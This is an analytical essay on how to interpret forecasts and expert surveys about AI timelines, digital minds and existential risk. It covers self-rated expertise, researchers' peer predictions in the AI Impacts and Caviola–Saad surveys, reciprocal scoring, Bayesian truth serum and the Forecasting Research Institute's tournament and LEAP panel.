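A researcher who combines many forecasts could give more weight to people who rate themselves highly, but this makes the combined forecast less accurate if the ratings are unrelated to accuracy. Suppose forecasters divide evenly among the ratings 1 to 5, their errors are independent and average zero, and the researcher weights each forecast by the forecaster's self-rating. The combined forecast from 100 people is then only about as accurate as an unweighted average of 82 people's forecasts, because it relies too heavily on those who gave themselves a 5.

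Better forecasters would have to rate themselves considerably higher to make up for this. If the average squared error falls in equal steps from rating 1 to rating 5, the weights help only when people who rate themselves 1 have more than twice the average squared error of people who rate themselves 5. Nothing in the tournament data suggests such a gap.

Atanasov and Himmelstein tested many possible predictors of accuracy together, using a regression method that drops any predictor that adds too little. It dropped self-rated expertise every time, whether or not the forecasters' past accuracy was available. When past accuracy is known, it is the best guide. Before any outcomes were known, the most useful predictor was how close a person's first forecasts were to the consensus. This closeness had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on other questions. It was informative about skill in this tournament,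 where the consensus was usually more accurate than most individuals. It would be misleading on a question that the consensus gets badly wrong, and would count against the few people who got it right.

Real expertise may not justify extra weight either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On the present evidence, a researcher combining forecasts should give no weight to how forecasters rank themselves.

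### Errors that everyone shares

Neither weighting forecasters nor ranking them can remove an error they all share. Suppose Marta gave an event an 80% chance, Tom gave it 60%, and it happened. If misleading news had lowered both forecasts by 30 percentage points, to 50% and 30%, both scores would have been much worse, but Marta would still have beaten Tom.

On a yes-or-no question, a shared error of this kind changes neither the order of people's opinions nor the order of their accuracy. On a question about dates, it still preserves the order of opinions but can change the order of accuracy. If HLMI arrives in 2040, a forecast of 2038 is more accurate than one of 2045. But if a shared error makes both forecasts ten years earlier, they become 2028 and 2035, and the later one is more accurate.

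A shared error can also affect an overall ranking. Before the misleading news, Marta led Tom by 0.12 on that question (a score of 0.04 against 0.16). Afterwards she led by 0.24 (0.25 against 0.49), so the question adds twice as much to the gap between their average scores. Dividing each question's scores by their spread reduces this problem.

A ranking hides improvements that everyone shares, just as it hides shared errors. Among people working alone in the Good Judgment Project, an hour of training reduced overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points. The leaderboard compared trained people only with other trained people, so their average rank couldn't reflect the improvement.

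Comparisons between questions are a bigger problem. Suppose a group gives 70% to each of many events, and 55% of the events on hard questions happen, but 85% of those on easy questions do. The shared error doesn't change which forecasters are more optimistic on any one question. But a reader who compares the 70% forecasts on a hard and an easy question will wrongly conclude that the two events are equally likely.

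Self-placement has the same weakness. If all forecasters rate themselves 2 on hard questions and 4 on easy ones, a researcher who compares ratings across questions will think the people who answered the easy ones are better forecasters. Scoring each person against the median would correct that mistake, but only after the outcomes are known.

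## What do AI researchers say about their standing among peers?

Nobody can score the dates AI researchers predict for HLMI until it arrives, but a surveyor can already check what researchers believe about one another's predictions. AI Impacts has asked researchers how much they disagree with the typical AI researcher. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts to predict the median answer of their own group.

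AI Impacts asked for opinion placement, and Caviola and Saad asked for a peer prediction. Neither survey asked people to rank their accuracy against their colleagues', so the reversal between easy and hard tasks, which concerns skill placement, doesn't apply directly to either. A later date for HLMI isn't a better or worse score than an earlier one, so we can't tell from the question's difficulty whether researchers will think their colleagues' dates are earlier or later than their own.

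### How far researchers think they disagree

"To what extent do you think you disagree," AI Impacts asked in 2016, "with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist?" Respondents could choose "A lot", "A moderate amount" or "Not much", and a text box invited those who disagreed to say why. (The numbers 17, 18 and 19 beside the options on the results page are codes from the survey software, not counts of answers. They also appear in the blank questionnaire that AI Impacts published.)

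In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), more than half of respondents chose "not much", although forecasts varied widely. AI Impacts inferred that researchers "don't seem to be aware that their predictions vary a lot".

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeats the question with the same three options, but AI Impacts left the answers out of its summary of the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". It is unclear whether AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024.

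The share who said "not much" may not really have fallen between 2016 and 2023. In 2023, 671 people answered this group of questions, so the 44% is accurate to within about four points. The 2016 figure is much less certain, because AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of questions, and only 118 people answered the question after the one on disagreement. If about as many answered the one on disagreement, the 2016 share would have to be around 54% or higher for us to rule out chance as the reason for the drop.

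Still, 56% of the 2023 respondents reported at least moderate disagreement with the typical researcher, whatever was true in 2016.

### Can most people be close to the middle when forecasts vary widely?

Suppose nine researchers give 50% dates for HLMI of 2035, 2045, 2050, 2055, 2057, 2060, 2065, 2100 and 2200. The median is 2057, and five of the nine are within eight years of it. Those five can reasonably say they disagree "not much" with the typical researcher, even though the nine dates span 165 years. So more than half of a group can choose "not much" without misjudging how widely the group's forecasts vary.

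"Not much" also has no fixed size, and someone who is very unsure of her own date may use it for a large difference. In 2016, the median answers were 15 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 40 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. A researcher who gave those answers thinks there is between a 10% and a 50% chance that HLMI will take more than 60 years. She may not see much disagreement with a colleague whose 50% date is 60 years away, although that is 20 years later than her own.

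The options also don't let respondents say whether their dates are earlier or later than the typical researcher's, which can hide mistakes. Marta, for example, thinks her date is five years earlier than the typical colleague's, when it is three years later. She would probably answer "not much", which would be correct even though she has the direction wrong.

If AI Impacts had asked researchers whether their dates were earlier or later than the group's median, it could have found some errors from the answers alone. At most half of a group can have dates earlier than its median, so if 70% had said theirs were earlier, at least 20% of the group would have been wrong. The actual question doesn't allow this check, because any set of answers to it could be true. For example, all the researchers could truthfully say "not much" if they all gave 2050, or "a lot" if half gave 2035 and half gave 2085,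 which would put the median midway between, at 2060.

A proper test of the inference would compare each researcher's answer with her own date. If researchers know roughly where they stand, those who said "a lot" should have given dates further from the median than those who said "not much" did. AI Impacts has released anonymised data from the 2022 round, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the full 2023 dataset.

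The fairest test would compare each person only with people who had answered the same version of the question about timing. AI Impacts asked some respondents when they expected HLMI and others when machines would be able to do all human occupations, so some people who answered the question on disagreement never gave a date for HLMI. Those who did give one had answered differently worded questions. In 2023, answers from people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied an even chance of HLMI within 34 years, while answers from people who gave years for fixed probabilities implied 17. Two researchers with the same beliefs could therefore look 17 years apart, and they couldn't have known this when they judged how far they disagreed with others.

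Even this test would show only whether researchers know how far their own forecasts are from the median. A researcher could know that her date is typical without knowing that a tenth of her colleagues expect HLMI a century later. To find out whether researchers know how much forecasts vary, a surveyor would have to ask about the variation, for example what share of colleagues gave a date within ten years of the median.

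### Who is the typical AI researcher?

Respondents may also have compared themselves with different people. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast for HLMI was 30 years away among researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years away among those who had studied in North America. A researcher who studied in Asia and expects HLMI in 30 years may therefore agree with the people she studied with but not with the field as a whole.

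There may be no typical researcher to compare oneself with. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and concluded that they hold two views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement with the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about, safety researchers averaged 1.86 and academics 3.18. If researchers do form two camps, hardly anyone may hold the median opinion, and people in each camp may think their own side is typical.

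Field's evidence for two separate camps is limited, though. Field identified the two views from correlations between answers to different statements. For instance, people who think we can always switch off a misbehaving AI also tend to think that others overstate the risks of catastrophe. The same correlations would appear if researchers' opinions ranged gradually from one extreme to the other, with most people in between. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers.

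Researchers may misjudge how common concern about AI is among their colleagues. Grace and colleagues asked how much "people's concerns about future risks from AI" are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In the same survey, 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction. Some researchers may therefore attribute serious concern to a poor understanding of the field, when many of their colleagues share it.

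This is only a possibility, because the question doesn't specify whose concerns it means. Grace and colleagues think the answers may reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands AI. A researcher could also give extinction a 5% chance and still think most people worry about AI for bad reasons. Measuring whether researchers misjudge their colleagues requires asking them for a numerical estimate about a specific group and comparing it with that group's own answers.

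### Predicting colleagues' answers about digital minds

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They told participants to consider only digital minds that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. Each participant gave a probability that such minds would exist by 2040 and predicted the median answer of the other experts in their own group. Part of participants' pay depended on the accuracy of their peer predictions.

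Participants made a second peer prediction, about public opinion. Assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, they estimated what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years later, and predicted their group's median estimate. The table compares each group's average prediction with its actual median.

| Group | People | Chance of digital minds by 2040: predicted / actual | Error | Share of citizens who will believe: predicted / actual | Error |
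|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% / 50% | −18 | 53.9% / 57.5% | −3.6 |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% / 50.5% | −8.5 | 46.6% / 55% | −8.4 |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% / 35% | −1.8 | 61.7% / 66% | −4.3 |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% / 15% | +15.4 | 57.5% / 64% | −6.5 |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% / 31.5% | +0.5 | Not reported | |

The AI experts made the largest error. On average, they expected their group's median probability for digital minds to be 32%, but it was 50%. By the indirect method, the typical AI expert therefore placed herself about 18 points above her colleagues, who on the whole agreed with her. The typical forecaster made the opposite mistake and placed herself about 15 points below her peers.

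In 2016, AI Impacts suspected that researchers overlooked how much they disagreed, but the AI experts in this survey seem to have imagined a disagreement that wasn't there. Both could be true, since a researcher can underestimate how widely opinions vary and also misjudge where the middle is. The surveys also asked about different events, and AI researchers may know more about their colleagues' views on HLMI, which they discuss more often than digital minds.

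Only the AI experts' error was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but Caviola and Saad report eight such tests across the two questions. If no group tended to misjudge its peers, and the tests were independent, there would still be about an 8% chance of at least one result that strong. The forecasters' error is even less certain. There were only seven of them, so if all seven answered, their median was the fourth-highest answer, and replacing one or two forecasters could have changed it a lot.

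On the second question, all four groups with reported results underestimated their peers' answers, but none of the errors was statistically significant. If each group had been equally likely to err in either direction, all four would have erred in the same direction one time in eight. The AI experts were off by only 3.6 points, so they don't seem to misjudge their colleagues on every subject.

### Why did the AI experts misjudge one another?

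Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations for the errors about 2040. Participants may have thought they had special information that made them more confident than their peers, or that other people were generally too cautious. Experts who expect digital minds soon may also be reluctant to say so, which would make this opinion seem rarer than it is. None of these explains why the forecasters expected their peers to give a higher probability than they did, but there were so few forecasters that this result may be due to chance.

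Caviola and Saad also suggest that their survey attracted people who expect digital minds relatively soon, and that participants didn't fully allow for this. They recruited partly through digital minds research groups and their own professional contacts, and they say the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. If so, the AI experts could have been right about AI experts in general and wrong only about the 18 who took part. At least one participant expected higher answers from digital minds researchers because of who would choose to respond. We can't tell how much of the error came from this, because the survey didn't also collect answers from a representative sample of the profession.

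Caution may explain part of the pattern too. The groups' actual medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%, but their average predictions ranged only from 30.4% to 42%, with four of the five between 30% and 34%. People who know little about their group's opinions might start from a rough guess of what experts in general think and adjust it only slightly. They would then underestimate a high median and overestimate a low one, as the AI experts and forecasters did.

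This resembles Moore and Healy's experiment, where people's estimates of another person's score differed too little between easy and hard quizzes. But an AI expert can expect her colleagues to give a lower probability than she does without thinking they are better or worse forecasters, so the similarity is no reason to expect AI researchers to underplace themselves on accuracy.

### Views that participants thought were unusual

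At the end of the survey, Caviola and Saad invited participants to describe any unconventional views that might explain why their answers differed from other people's. Their views of one another conflicted. Some thought others underestimated the chance of digital minds arriving soon, while some expected many others to be less open to the idea, and some expected others to be much more confident than they themselves were.

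We can compare a few of these self-descriptions with the rest of the survey. One view that participants reported as unusual was that something can have welfare without subjective experience. This view probably was unusual, since the median participant gave only a 10% chance that this was possible for a computer system. Another was that digital minds' welfare will be slightly positive on balance. This view seems to have been fairly ordinary, since the group also leaned slightly towards a positive answer, though without a consensus.

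One participant predicted that their views on AI timelines and digital sentience would be similar to those of others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, but very different from those of the median person in wealthy countries. The gap may be smaller than predicted on the timing of digital sentience. Caviola and Saad cite a survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) in which AI researchers and the American public both gave 2050 as the median year by which there would be a 50% chance that AI systems with subjective experience exist. Caviola and Saad's own participants also gave digital minds a median 50% chance by 2050. The surveys used different definitions, and this participant's own forecast may not have been typical of the group, so we can't say that the self-description was wrong.

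We can't tell from these answers how often experts misjudge their standing. Caviola and Saad asked only for unusual views, so people who thought their opinions were ordinary had nothing to report. They also summarised the answers by theme, without saying how many people gave each one. The answers are more useful for seeing whom people compare themselves with. Some participants had other philosophers in mind, and others had AI experts, the public or other survey participants in mind.

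### Do people who know their peers' opinions make different forecasts?

Caviola and Saad also tested whether people who predicted their peers' answers well had different beliefs about digital minds. They averaged each participant's accuracy on the two peer predictions and correlated it with about 50 other answers. Four correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with the two or three we would expect by chance. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

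They nevertheless saw a pattern in the answers about growth. Participants had estimated how long it would take, after the first digital mind, for digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as various numbers of humans. Better peer predictors tended to expect shorter times:

| Capacity equal to | Correlation between accuracy about peers and expected time | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | −0.18 | 0.217 |
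| 1 million humans | −0.29 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion humans | −0.34 | 0.016 |
| 1 trillion humans | −0.37 | 0.009 |

The quarter of participants who predicted their peers most accurately gave a median estimate of two years for the capacity of a billion humans, compared with about five years among all participants. Caviola and Saad think the results are consistent enough that they may point to a real relationship, but they advise caution.

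The consistency of the four correlations adds little evidence, because someone who expects digital minds to match a billion humans quickly will usually expect them to match a million quickly too. Three of the four significant results in the whole analysis come from this set of questions.

Even a real relationship wouldn't mean that the better peer predictors are right about digital minds. A participant who assumes that her colleagues agree with her will predict the median well only if her own opinion is typical, so an accurate prediction wouldn't show any insight into her colleagues. Caviola and Saad add that some participants may have been good at guessing who else was taking the survey, which would help them predict the group's median but not how fast the population of digital minds will grow.

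## Can predictions of peers' answers stand in for probabilities of events?

Some researchers nevertheless use peer predictions for questions whose outcomes are decades away. They pay forecasters to predict one another's answers, or use those predictions to decide which answer to believe.

### Paying forecasters to match one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a method for questions that nobody can settle soon, or ever. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Each forecaster earns more the closer her prediction is to that median. If she expects the other team to work hard and aim for the truth, her best guess at their answer should be the same as her best guess at the truth.

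People can match one another's answers without doing any work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without any research, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all give the same number, none of them gains by changing her answer. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always does the work, that the others know this, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. The last assumption is doubtful for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), since well-informed researchers disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

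Private evidence causes another problem. Suppose all researchers start from a shared estimate that HLMI will arrive in 2055. Each then finds her own evidence and gives it the same weight as the shared estimate. Marta's evidence points to 2035, so she estimates 2045. Because she thinks HLMI will arrive in 2045, her best guess is that her colleagues' evidence points to that date too. She therefore expects them to estimate 2050, halfway between 2055 and 2045. She gave these two dates, 2045 for herself and 2050 for her colleagues, on her questionnaire, and the gap between them is not irrational.

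Under reciprocal scoring, however, Marta would score best by submitting 2050, although she believes 2045. If she expects her colleagues to adjust their forecasts in the same way, she should submit 2052.5, and if they expect her to do that, they should move later still. The process ends with everyone submitting 2055, regardless of their evidence. Karger and colleagues mention a theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen (2014) that games like this elicit what forecasters know in common, but their own model avoids the problem by assuming that forecasters start with no shared estimate.

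As a remedy, they suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. This helps with an obscure article that anyone might come across, but less with evidence that people interpret differently, because whoever finds such evidence still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

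### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of winning $100, and also recruited 17 superforecasters. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the first group's average, so lower is better. (The medians are all negative because a few very bad forecasts raised that average.)

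| Group | Who won a prize | Error of best guesses | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 433 participants | People drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| 428 participants | Those closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 423 participants | Those closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | Those closest to the outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best guesses, paying people to match the superforecasters worked as well as paying them to match the outcomes, and both worked better than a lottery. The two groups also spent about the same time on the survey. But participants also gave ranges, and when Karger and colleagues scored the whole range, those paid to match the superforecasters did reliably worse than those paid to match the outcomes (p = 0.03). This matters for AI surveys, which often ask for several points on a range of dates.

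The experiment also did not test reciprocal prediction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that the participants were predicting a separately recruited panel of experts who were not predicting them in return. The superforecasters earned their prizes by matching the outcomes, which tied their answers directly to the truth, but neither team has that tie on a question about 2100.

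In the second study, two teams did predict each other's answers. About a dozen proven forecasters on each team spent two weeks in summer 2020 estimating American deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under 13 policies or bundles of policies, such as a federal mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order by lives saved in 2020 (a correlation of 0.83), although they hadn't communicated.

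Their forecasts of total deaths agreed but were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The true figure for 2020 was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so it was within the range they had thought plausible, and other projections made at the time were similar to theirs. Both teams were reading the same published models and news stories, so they could agree closely and both be wrong. Nobody can check the policy rankings this way, because most of the policies never took effect as described.

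Some forecasters also said they hadn't always reported exactly what they believed. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they always had. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but estimated that their answers differed from their beliefs by only 15% on average.

### Rewarding honesty

Dražen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", which he proposed in 2004, has a different purpose. It encourages people to give their honest opinion when nobody can check it. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each option. If she chooses answer $k$, her score in the simplest version is

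$$\ln\frac{x_k}{y_k} + \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{p_j}{x_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the share of people who chose answer $j$, $p_j$ is the share she predicted, and $y_k$ is the average share people predicted for her answer (a geometric average, which multiplies the predictions instead of adding them). The first term raises her score if her answer is more common than people predicted. The second is zero if her predictions were perfect and negative otherwise.

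Suppose 30% of researchers say that HLMI will arrive by 2040, and everyone had predicted that 20% would. Each person who said yes gets $\ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41$ for her answer, and each person who said no gets $\ln(0.7/0.8) = -0.13$. Everyone also loses 0.03 for predicting inaccurately.

This seems to invite people to pick whichever answer they expect others to underestimate. Prelec saw that this should be their own opinion. If a researcher thinks HLMI will arrive by 2040, her opinion is evidence about what her peers think, so she should expect that view to be somewhat more common than people who don't share it expect. The argument requires many respondents who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and who all use their own opinions as evidence in this way. Answering honestly is then each person's best strategy, as long as she expects the others to be honest too.

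Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, tested the method where they knew roughly how honest answers should be distributed, though not who was lying. For instance, if people privately roll a die, about one in six should report a six. They found that the method made answers more honest. It also changed the answers in a marketing survey, but there they had no honest distribution for comparison.

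An honest forecast can still be wrong, so this method can't establish when HLMI will arrive. It would be most useful where researchers have a reason to hide their views. Caviola and Saad suspect that experts who expect digital minds soon have such a reason.

### Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted

Thirteen years later, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) used the same two questions to find the correct answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, they asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city. A minority said no, presumably because they knew that the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, whereas people who said no expected to be outnumbered. As a result, "no", the correct answer, got more votes than people had predicted. Prelec and colleagues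 call this the "surprisingly popular" answer.

They explain why this works by imagining two possible worlds. In the first, Philadelphia is the capital, and 90% of people say yes when asked if it is. In the second, which is the actual world, it isn't the capital, and 60% say yes. People know these percentages but not which world they live in. Suppose they at first think the two worlds equally likely, then treat their own hunch as evidence. Someone inclined to say yes gives the first world a probability of $0.9/(0.9+0.6) = 60\%$ and predicts that $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 60 = 78\%$ of people will say yes. Someone inclined to say no gives the first world 20% and predicts 66%.

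| | If Philadelphia were the capital | Since it is not |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 90% | 60% |
| Average prediction of how many will say yes | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Yes | No |

The majority says yes in both worlds, so counting votes doesn't show which world we're in. We can find out by comparing the vote with the predictions, because the predictions always fall between 60% and 90%, while the actual vote is at one end of that range.

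Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 two-option items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on questions about state capitals but only 14% on a set of general-knowledge questions, where people usually predicted a fairly even split. When predictions are near 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is usually the majority's answer. On the 290 items for which people also reported their confidence, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence did.

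The method did well on art prices, where majority votes were too cautious. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals recognised this only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and counting votes in effect counted that fact once per person. The surprisingly popular answer was "expensive" whenever more than about a quarter of the professionals chose it.

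The other items asked dermatologists whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. All these questions already had answers when people voted, and someone in each group could in principle have known the truth. No group of researchers knows when HLMI will arrive. The method can identify the right answer only if today's opinions differ between the case where HLMI arrives by 2040 and the case where it doesn't. If its arrival depends on a discovery that someone might or might not make in 2035, opinions in 2026 could be exactly the same in both cases.

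Prelec and colleagues accept this limit. They write that when the evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong, and they suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence". A surveyor could use the method to find out what the evidence on AI supports, but it would give her only a yes or a no, so she couldn't tell a 55% chance from a 95% one.

She also can't simply apply the rule to medians. Caviola and Saad's AI experts gave digital minds a higher probability than they predicted their group would give, while the forecasters gave a lower one than they predicted for theirs. If she treated each gap as a clue, she would raise the experts' higher estimate and lower the forecasters' lower one.

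### Accuracy about others in the extinction tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommended scoring forecasters partly on how well they predict one another's judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in its tournament on threats to humanity, which began a few months later in 2022, and paid participants for predicting other people's forecasts. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, explains that participants could not collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world.

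The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who predicted others' views more accurately gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the experts' estimates were considerably higher.

It would be easy to conclude that the lower estimates are more trustworthy. But the same pattern can appear when nobody knows anything about anyone else. Suppose five forecasters each assume that the others agree with them:

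| Own estimate of the chance of extinction | Predicted median | Actual median | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 30% | 30% | 1% | 29 |

The three people who predicted their peers' answers most accurately gave extinction a probability of 1% or less, and the two least accurate gave 10% and 30%. Their ranking would be the same whether the real chance of extinction was 0.01% or 20%, because accuracy here is calculated without it. A probability can't be lower than zero, so anyone far from a median of 1% must be above it. So when most of a group thinks an event very unlikely, and people assume that others agree with them, those who give high probabilities will predict their peers' answers least accurately.

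Real participants discussed the questions with one another, so they presumably didn't rely only on their own opinions when predicting their peers' answers. Still, those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk, as the example suggests they would. It would be fairer to compare people whose own forecasts were equally far from the median. That would help distinguish those who understood their peers from those who were merely typical, though it wouldn't show who was right about extinction.

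People who accurately predict their peers' answers could still be better forecasters in general. Forecasters close to the consensus did better in the Good Judgment Project, and someone who predicts the consensus well may have a similar advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is testing whether such predictions are early indicators of how reliable people's long-range forecasts are, and it plans to compare accuracy over short, medium and long periods in the coming decades.

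Researchers have barely begun to test whether people who predict their peers' answers well also predict events well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Even if good peer predictors did well on these, they would share any error that the whole group made about extinction, and scoring them on how well they predict the group's views would reward them for sharing it.

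### How a share of votes became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant, but human-run laboratories still make nearly all real scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The moderate scenario lies between them.

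The survey asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress AI had made, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A model that expects a presidential candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning the election. The survey's answers are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose Marta, Tom and a third person join the panel:

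| Panellist | What she or he expects | Answer to the 2025 question | Chance that a majority chooses "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Exactly 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" | 30% | 0% |
| Tom | A 30% chance that everyone will, and a 70% chance that nobody will | 30% | 30% |
| Third panellist | A 50% chance that 60% of the panel will, and a 50% chance that nobody will | 30% | 50% |

All three answer 30%, although Marta is certain that most of the panel won't choose "rapid" and the third panellist thinks there is an even chance that most will. An expected share of 30% is compatible with any chance of a majority from zero to just under 60%. Tom answers 30% because he reports the average of the shares he thinks possible. If he reported the most likely share, he would answer 0%.

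An expected share of votes does correspond to one probability, the chance that a randomly chosen panellist will pick "rapid" in 2030. This equals the chance of the scenario itself only if everyone chooses "rapid" when it is the best match and nobody does when it isn't. If panellists sometimes disagree, the two come apart. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress will best match the rapid scenario. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it does, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then answer

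$$0.1 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 26\%$$

A reader who took her answer for a probability would think the scenario more than twice as likely as she does.

One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, citing research on reciprocal scoring and related methods. But under reciprocal scoring Marta would predict other people's median probability, which is itself a probability, whereas in the LEAP question she predicts how many people will choose a scenario. By early December 2025, the institute had revised its report and public announcement, which now describe the 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

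The revision doesn't settle another complaint, that respondents had no option for less progress than the slow scenario describes. In that scenario, AI can already do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours. The author replied that the slow scenario would also be the best match for anything slower. That is a reasonable reading of the question, but it means the 28% covers futures in which AI hardly improves at all, as well as the one the survey described.

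### Asking for the chance of a majority

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked a similar but clearer question, which was how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert answered 80%.

With this wording, the three panellists would give different answers. If they had the same expectations about this vote as about the one on rapid progress, Marta would answer 0%, Tom 30% and the third panellist 50%. The wording also reduces the distortion caused by split votes. In the example where 80% of the panel recognises rapid progress and 20% sees it where there is none, the majority is right whether or not rapid progress happens. Someone who gives the scenario a 10% chance would therefore put the chance of a majority at 10%,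 instead of the 26% she answered under the 2025 wording.

However, the event is still a vote, and a majority could be wrong or slow to agree. To count as general intelligence under the panel's definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Few panellists will be able to judge this for every occupation. The panel's membership will also change long before 2100, so forecasters must guess who will be voting as well as what AI will be able to do.

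Even so, a future panel's vote is more closely tied to the truth than present-day peers' forecasts are. The people voting will have seen what AI can do, whereas a team in a reciprocal scoring exercise knows no more about the future than the people predicting it. But the panel might take several years to recognise artificial general intelligence. The median expert expects the majority to form in 2050, if it ever does, and with such a delay the technology would have arrived earlier.

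## How far can absolute estimates of AI timelines and risk be trusted?

Most people who quote AI surveys want the absolute estimates, such as the even chance of HLMI by 2042. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but surveyors can ask the same question in different words to see whether the answers agree, and they can check earlier AI forecasts whose outcomes are now known. If the answers change with the wording, they are unstable, but only outcomes can show whether forecasters expected too much or too little.

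### Asking for a date or for a probability

In 2016, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for dates and the other half for probabilities. The first group's median answer was that HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 40 years. The second group was meant to give the chance of HLMI within 50 years, as it did for the other milestones, but a typing mistake changed the 50 to 40, which allowed an unusually direct comparison. The second group's median answer was 30%.

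AI Impacts published medians for several jobs too:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance (first group) | Chance within a set time (second group) |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% within 10 years |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30% within 10 years, 60% within 20 |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% within 20 years, 50% within 50 |
| HLMI | 40 | 30% within 40 years |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% within 50 years |

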